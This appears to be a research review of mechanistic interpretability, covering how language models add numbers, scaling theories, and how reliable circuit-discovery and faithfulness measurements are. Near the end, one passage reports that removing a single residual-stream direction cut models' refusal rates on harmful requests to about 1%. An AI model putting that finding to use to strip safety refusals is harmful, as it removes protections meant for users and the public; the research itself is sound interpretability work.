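Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a combination of a straight line and several circles:

vector for a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

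The matrix C maps these nine values into the model's activation space. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. On this account, the model adds by rotation, using a form of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers to the final position, MLPs 14 to 18 compute the sum's position on each circle, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert those positions into logits.

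To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a prompt with a different first number and patched in the fitted vector for the original number. This raised the original answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activation and 3.09 for a fitted polynomial. This is good evidence for the circles, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. That gap matters because small networks trained on modular addition can have similar circles and still process them differently.

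*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues for the rival account, that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules held in single neurons. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those results. Other neurons respond to even numbers, or to results with a certain last digit. For "226 − 68", several rules each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the later MLPs were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and 91% of them matched at least one rule.

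The two accounts disagree over whether the neurons jointly compute the sum or each independently support some answers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents this as a disagreement between algorithmic computation and heuristic pattern matching, but those categories overlap. For example, a neuron that responds to every result with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 follows a rule, but its response also has a period of 5, so it could be part of a rotation.

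The main evidence for each account also comes from a different model. Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly studied GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles for the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well, even though it was the most accurate of their three models (98.0%, against 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia). They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

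### What should happen when neurons are missing?

The rotation account implies particular errors. Suppose that a model gives each candidate answer a score based on how well it matches the sum on the four circles, with all the circles counting equally. If a candidate differs from the right answer by d, then

score = cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)

| Distance from the right answer | All four periods | Without period 2 | Without period 100 |
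|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 3.31 | 2.31 | 3.00 |

With all four periods, the wrong answers that score closest to the right one differ from it by 10, because they match it exactly on three of the four circles. Without period 2, the right answer's lead over the numbers next to it shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88, so errors of 1 should become more common. Without period 100, answers that differ by a multiple of 10 tie, although the straight line may still separate them.

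The rule account instead implies that removing one rule should only partly reduce the model's performance on the problems it covers, since other rules support the same answers. Removing all the rules that apply to a problem should make the model fail on it.

The accounts also make different predictions about weaker models. If a smaller model had the same circles with more noise, it should first make errors of 10. If it had fewer rules, it should fail on the problems the missing rules cover. Early in training, a model that lacked one period should make errors with the matching spacing, while a model accumulating rules should improve gradually across different kinds of problems. Predicting an accuracy figure would require further assumptions about the amount of noise or the strength of each rule.

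### What researchers measured

When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule from Llama3-8B, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. This fits the rule account, but a fall of 10 or 60 points would also have fit.

Nikankin and colleagues then made a more specific prediction. For each problem, they used the two numbers and the answer to work out which rules should apply, and removed neurons that follow those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons that follow other rules. The result held in all four models they tested, including Llama3-70B.

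The rule account did worse at predicting the intact model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the model fails where too few rules apply, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was only slightly higher on the problems the model solved. Counting rules would therefore poorly predict which problems a weaker model will get wrong.

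GPT-J's errors fit the rotation account better. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. Instead, the final logits repeated with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above or below the correct answer also had high logits, and they sloped slightly in favor of smaller numbers. This explains the errors well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark worked it out after seeing them.

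Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of training and found that the final set of rule neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their rules until the end of training supplied an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint. But step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the study doesn't cover the period when the model was learning to add.

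Neither study compares a competent model with a smaller model from the same family that adds badly. Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B both scored 97% on addition with numbers up to 300, so there was no loss to predict. Pythia-6.9B scored only 30% on those sums and GPT-J 23%, far below their scores in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used smaller numbers and a prompt with added instructions. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers in a separate region of activation space, so an explanation fitted to numbers below 100 may not apply to larger ones.

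A separately trained model may not have the circles either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, the tokenizer affects whether periodic structure forms. Splitting numbers into several tokens forces the model to compute sums modulo 1,000, which produces circles. When each number is one token, several strategies work, and the representations the model learns depend unpredictably on the optimizer.

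### Narrow neurons that form a rotation

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining the two accounts. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and could move six places around it. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model often answered "February".

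They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total. Each neuron responds to a narrow pattern of inputs, as the rule account implies. But the neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the combined output of each group gives the sum's position on a circle with that period. So a neuron that looks like a separate rule can be part of a group that carries out one step of a rotation.

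Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. This contrast is much stronger evidence than the first drop alone, because the control removed hundreds of times as many neurons and did far less damage. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to neighboring numbers of the wrong parity, as the rotation account predicts.

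Patching from months to addition also sometimes made the model answer 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100, so none of the circles can distinguish 14 from 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because it never needs to.

These experiments cover only one model and don't show that GPT-J's neurons form the same groups. The circles may also be only part of the mechanism, since Feucht and colleagues had to amplify them tenfold to steer the model's answers. The damage from removing arithmetic neurons seems fairly specific, though, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier ablations as leaving many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

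### How small errors add up

For a task with several steps, a researcher may be able to predict a model's accuracy from how often it gets each step right. If the steps fail independently, then

accuracy on the whole task = (accuracy on one step)^(number of steps)

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes four steps correctly 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. The table shows how this rate changes as the accuracy of each step improves.

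| Accuracy on one step | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 24% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |

If only complete answers to the 20-step task were scored, the score would stay near zero until each step was about 90% accurate, then rise rapidly. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the underlying part had improved smoothly. A smaller model that scores zero on long problems may therefore have a slightly worse version of the same mechanism, and researchers have to score the individual steps to find out.

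The formula also requires errors at different steps to be independent. If a model's errors at every step fall on the same 5% of problems, its accuracy is 95% for any number of steps.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tests whether a model uses one circuit for sums of different lengths. The test covers Gemma 2 2B on numbers of 1 to 8 digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun scores every connection e in the model:

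score of e = average (loss with e ablated − loss of the intact model)

Sun estimates these scores with the attribution method EAP-IG, then compares the resulting rankings of the model's roughly 79,000 connections for two combinations. If the rank correlation is at least 0.6, Sun treats the circuits as equivalent. By this test, the 64 combinations fall into about five families, such as sums of two numbers of equal length and sums in which the first number is longer. The model therefore doesn't seem to apply one procedure to all lengths. Swapping the two lengths also changes its accuracy, sometimes by more than 20 points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer.

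Within a family, accuracy falls smoothly with length. Sun argues that a sum of two-digit numbers needs at least four single-digit steps, each about 95% accurate, and fits the curve

accuracy = b − c × 0.95^(ax)

where x is the total number of digits. The curve accounts for more than 99% of the variation in two of the families, but this is much weaker evidence of compounding than it sounds. Sun fits a, b and c to the data, and each family has at most eight lengths. Because a is free, the choice of 0.95 makes no difference: with a = 2, for example, the curve is the same as for steps that are 90.25% accurate with a = 1. Depending on the signs of a and c, the formula can also describe accuracy that falls faster and faster, which is not what compounding predicts. A real test would be to estimate the accuracy of one step from short sums and predict the accuracy of longer ones before measuring it.

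Different circuits don't necessarily mean different algorithms either, as Sun acknowledges. But comparing circuits can suggest where to look for failures. Sun found that phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, used significantly different circuits for logical expressions such as "not True" with and without parentheses. Adding parentheses doesn't change the value of these expressions, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 40%.

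### Which skills does a smaller model lack?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a general theory of what models gain as they grow. They suggest that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the k-th most common is useful on a share of tokens

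p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

A model with n quanta still does badly on tokens that need a rarer one. Adding up p_k for every k above n gives a total proportional to 1/n^α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, so

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ 1 / N^α

The average loss therefore falls smoothly as models get larger, even though each quantum appears all at once. A model one-tenth the size of another should have the most common tenth of the larger model's quanta and none of the rest.

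Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks of varying frequency. In each, a small network had to compute whether three particular bits in a string contained an even or odd number of ones. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had a fairly sharp width threshold, but the average loss fell smoothly as width increased.

Real language models fit the theory less clearly. In six Pythia models, loss followed the predicted curve with α = 0.083, but Michaud and colleagues left the largest model they tested out of the estimate because it didn't fit. Loss dropped suddenly at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. This would fit the theory if most tokens need several quanta, but that assumption also makes the theory harder to refute. The sudden drops could be noise, because the comparison had only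 one training run of each size.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens by which parameters would change most to improve each prediction. If quanta are real, the sizes of these groups should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which corresponds to an α of 0.24, almost three times the value from the loss curve. The uncertainty in the exponent is at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it.

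Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence on frequency in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks whose frequency they controlled. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. The rarest versions appeared once in every ten training batches. Models learned common tasks before rare ones, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. They also answered unseen pairs correctly, so they had not just memorized the examples.

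In contrast to the quantization model, Huang and colleagues argue that a small model may have enough capacity for a rare task, but that updates from common tasks erase what it learns before the next example arrives. They tested this by presenting examples in clusters with longer gaps between them, while keeping the overall frequency the same. Performance got worse as the gaps grew. Frequency and model size are therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn a skill.

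Their mathematical model also allows partial learning. Each task consists of several features, and a feature's usefulness is how often the task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to the task. A network keeps the most useful features it has room for, so a smaller network may have only some of the features a task needs, in which case it would do the task badly instead of failing completely. Michaud and colleagues themselves say that strict all-or-nothing learning is probably their riskiest assumption. They also point out that quanta may depend on one another, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

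The theory's prediction for addition depends on which mechanistic account is right. If addition consists of hundreds of independent rules, it should improve gradually as models get larger, but if it needs only a few groups of periodic neurons, it could improve in a few large steps. To predict which will happen, researchers need to know how many separate parts the ability has as well as how often sums appear in the training data.

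### Proving a minimum accuracy

The strictest quantitative prediction is a proof that a model's accuracy can't fall below a certain level. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and used an explanation of the mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The proof should take much less computation than testing every possible input, of which there are about 16.8 million for four numbers from 0 to 63.

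Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Researchers can test whether an explanation carries over to another network by running the same proof strategy on that network's weights, as Wu and colleagues did with networks from different seeds.

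The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each change the right answer's lead by up to 0.3 logits. Many of these changes may cancel out in practice, but the proof has to allow for a total change of 3 logits. It therefore can't guarantee that the model will choose the right answer when that answer leads by 2 logits, even if the model always does.

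Gross and colleagues used networks with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs, so their method is far from covering addition in a language model. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted periodic formulas, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Assuming the worst case for the remaining error would probably leave no guarantee.

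## When two models' circuits differ, is it the models or the method?

To compare a weak model with a strong one, researchers usually have to find a circuit in each. Every search involves choices, such as which sentences to use, what to substitute for a disabled part, and how well the circuit has to perform. Different choices can produce different circuits even in the same model, as two attribution methods did in Li and Subramani's experiments. Searches may therefore find different circuits in two models that share a mechanism. A search can also combine parts of several mechanisms in one circuit, so two models' circuits may match even though their mechanisms differ.

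### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the words in the prompts. Their main task was copying. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and the first five again, and should then predict the sixth. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task. They used four frequency bands and a control set of words sampled in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and extracted one circuit per set from each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

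Their search method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and tests its connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value it would carry on an altered prompt, in which random words replace the second copy of the five words. If this changes the model's output by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

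| Pythia model | Connections in the model | Share kept | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
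| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Two circuits extracted from the 1.4-billion-parameter model for the same word-frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits for rare and common words, which shared little more than a third of their combined connections. Each circuit also worked nearly as well on the other bands' prompts. The low overlap is therefore not good evidence that the model handles rare words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the connections found in only one band's circuit and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, so these connections were hardly specialized.

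The falling share of connections is a poor measure of how compact the mechanism is, because the models differ in their total number of connections. The smallest model's 30.9% is about 410 connections, while the largest model's 2.8% is about 2,260. The 1-billion model keeps a larger share than the 410-million one, but it has far fewer connections in total. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each model.

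The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words are somewhat larger and include most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly between bands, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

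Finding no difference in mechanism could mean that the test can't detect one, so the researchers built a case with two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. All six met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for detecting a difference. These two mechanisms were about as separate as they could be, so the method might still miss a subtler difference in Pythia.

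### Circuits for variants of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the kind of item (letters instead of names). They used GPT-2 small and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG and tested it on other variants of the same task.

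A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise in the test sentences. In entity binding, one of the tasks, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
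| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded when each direction is counted separately. Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5, for example, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

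These results don't really conflict with the ones from Pythia. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed and changed only the words, while Rai and colleagues changed what the model had to process. In sequence completion, the task closest to copying, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. The two studies also apply different standards, and the gap between 92.1% and 71.7% in Pythia-1.4B might well have counted as a one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' rule. Their noise estimate covers only the choice of test sentences, not how much a circuit would change if they searched again with new sentences of the same kind.

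A one-way transfer is ambiguous. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three. The longer sums may use the same mechanism with extra steps, or the two mechanisms may overlap only partly. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that one model does a single task in different ways. A researcher who used different variants of IOI for a small model and a large one could therefore find a mismatch that model size did not cause.

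### One circuit from two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also show how a false match could arise. They searched for a single circuit in Llama using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding problems, and the search merged two mechanisms without lowering faithfulness. The merged circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuit for each task. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the separate entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the merged circuit, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither.

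The same thing could happen within one task. Suppose one model answers most IOI sentences by suppressing the repeated name and the rest by another method, while a second model uses that other method for most sentences and suppression for the rest. If researchers average importance scores over all the sentences, they could find the parts for both methods in both models, so the circuits would look alike.

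Rai and colleagues suggest computing importance scores for each example, grouping examples with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. In a GPT-2 dataset that mixed IOI with sequence completion, every group contained only one of the two tasks. For pairs of variants within a single task, the method mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, it didn't consistently reveal more structure than random groups did.

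### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and a score above 100% means the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the whole model's.

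Several choices affected the result:

- Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but disabled whole heads to test it. Disabling individual connections instead gave much higher scores.
- Replacing outputs with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- Disabling parts at every token position, and not just at those the circuit leaves out, lowered the scores too.
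- Averages over more sentences gave higher scores.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the researcher averages the logit differences before computing a percentage or computes a percentage for each sentence and then averages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%, while computing percentages first gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores the second way. Faithfulness also varied widely between sentences, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

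Different ablations test different things, so a better technique can't settle some of the disagreement. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of the model's connections carries information that the program uses only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input preserves the positions, so the circuit doesn't need the connection under that ablation, but it does when the activation is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the positions. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

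An indirect object identification (IOI) circuit found with zero ablation should include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. A circuit found with mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average over similar sentences, can leave that out. If one research group uses zero ablation on a small model and another uses mean ablation on a large model, their circuits should differ even if both models do the task the same way.

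Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, deal with some of these choices by fixing them. Every prompt comes with a set altered version, since the altered prompt partly defines the task. If it contains a random new name, for instance, the test is whether the circuit can tell the right name from a random one. They define faithfulness as

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

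and measure it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. One summary measure is the area under the resulting curve, and the other is the area between the curve and f = 1. If f were 1.5 at half the sizes and 0.5 at the other half, the first measure would be 1, which looks perfect, while the second would be 0.5, where 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues designed these measures to compare search methods, but they would also let researchers compare models without relying on a single circuit size. Researchers would still have to decide whether to compare equal shares of connections or equal numbers, because one percent of the connections is 13 in Pythia-70M and about 800 in Pythia-1.4B.

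### Several perfect circuits in one network

Even if researchers fix the inputs and the scoring rule, more than one circuit may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

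They found 85 circuits in this one network that gave the right answer every time. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out each algorithm's steps. An algorithm passed if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

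When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, with no further reduction beyond four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so it constrains an explanation far less than thousands of varied sentences would. The decline with additional gates fits this. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers are as narrow as the XOR network's. Nobody can count every circuit in a language model, but the Pythia results suggest that the problem persists there, since circuits with little overlap did the same job. Two researchers could therefore study identical copies of a model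 and each report a different circuit that passes every test.

### How many heads does IOI need?

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking a narrower question. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. They take two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so the right answer is "Mary" for one and "John" for the other. They run the model on the first prompt, but at the last token they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs on the second prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers the second prompt's answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

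They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from Stanford's Mistral project, which differ from one another only in random seed. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The table gives the success rate of the best subset of each size.

| Model | Accuracy on IOI | Best single head | Best two | Best three | Best four | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
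|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 2 | 2 |

At a 90% success threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the five retrained Mistral models needs two. This difference doesn't depend on the exact threshold, because GPT-2 small's best pair succeeds less than half the time. But it may not be due to the seed, because the Mistral models share a training recipe that differs from OpenAI's, including in the data and a detail of how attention works. Comparing the Mistral models with each other is a better test of seeds. Their circuits are the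 same size at 90% but differ in size at 95%. Their best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so a threshold within that range turns a small difference in success rate into a difference of one head in circuit size.

The number of heads needed for 95% can also change during training. In one of the retrained models, it went from two to three and back over the second half of training, while accuracy on IOI stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A researcher comparing two of these checkpoints could report that the circuit had grown or shrunk, when the best pair of heads had only dropped below 95% or risen back above it.

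### How many interventions are enough?

A success rate close to the threshold also takes far more data to classify. If Δ is the distance between the best set's true success rate and the threshold τ, and α is the accepted chance of a false claim, then for small distances

interventions needed ≥ 2τ(1 − τ) × ln(1/α) / Δ² (approximately)

With a threshold of 90% and a 5% chance of error, the theoretical minimum number of interventions is about 0.54 / Δ², where Δ is the distance from the threshold. A distance of one percentage point requires at least 5,400 interventions, and half a point requires at least four times as many. He and colleagues' tests needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum but followed the same inverse-square pattern. Confirming that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small, where the best set is about half a point above the threshold, typically took 93,916 interventions. Confirming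 that two heads are enough in seed 81, where the best set is 7.5 points above, took 391.

Researchers usually measure many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report the smallest that passes. With hundreds of candidates, one may pass by luck. In simulations where even the best set's true score was half a point below the threshold, this procedure gave a false pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The stricter test gave no false passes in 3,600 attempts.

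He and colleagues then applied their method to seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task that they tested, they did the following:

1. They searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study.
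2. They wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at threshold τ", together with the sets they would test and a range for the number of interventions each claim would need.
3. They ran the test on new prompts until the evidence was sufficient.
4. They checked each successful set on a further sample.

The tests confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions fell within the range the researchers had registered, which they had designed to hold 80% of the time. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers registered only claims that the pilot study already supported. The accuracy of the registered ranges is the stronger result, since it shows that researchers can plan how much evidence a claim requires. The same procedure confirmed claims about refusals.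 In the five models that refused most harmful requests, removing one direction from the residual stream cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

Showing that no smaller set would work is much harder, because researchers have to rule out every alternative. Testing all pairs of heads took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions per model and task. He et al. could establish an exact circuit size in six of 16 cases. These include recalling capitals, which needs three heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 3-billion-parameter model.

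For IOI, the search only narrowed the number of heads needed to a range in each Qwen2.5 model: 3 to 4 heads at 0.5 billion parameters, 3 to 5 at 1.5 billion, 3 to 6 at 3 billion and 2 to 7 at 7.6 billion. The upper limits rise with model size, much as circuits grew with size in Tigges and colleagues' study. But the ranges overlap, so all four models could need three or four heads. The search may be worse at finding the smallest set in a larger model.

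### What to fix before comparing two models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Pythia-1.4B does IOI the same way as Pythia-160M. The researcher should give both models the same sentences and the same altered versions, and analyze two-person and three-person sentences separately. The ablations must also match in what replaces a part, at which positions, and whether they disable whole components or single connections. That last choice can decide the result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core that all their conditions shared in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 points higher with every outgoing connection of the core's components intact than with only the connections ACDC had selected.

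The researcher should choose several thresholds in advance and report the success rate for each circuit size, so that readers can see whether a difference is large or depends on the choice of threshold. Repeating the search on fresh sentences shows how much circuits vary within one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that most of the searches find. A difference between the models should exceed both this variation and the variation between seeds.

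Testing one circuit on the other's data exposed the false differences in Pythia. The same test works for two checkpoints of one training run but not for models of different sizes, so for those researchers have to compare what each circuit's parts do.

The prediction also has to follow from the explanation. The IOI account doesn't predict how many heads in another model suppress the repeated name or copy the other one, so it isn't contradicted if the small model uses two heads and the large one uses four. A suitable prediction is that swapping the suppressing heads' outputs between two prompts makes the name movers attend to the other name, in both models and in at least a stated share of sentences. Before running the test, the researcher should register that share, the number of interventions and the result that would count as a different mechanism.

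Registration adds little computation. The registered tests by He and colleagues used only 340,000 interventions, compared with about 8 million for pilot studies and the search for candidate sets. Repeated searches require much more computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours on a graphics processor to extract 75 circuits from models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.
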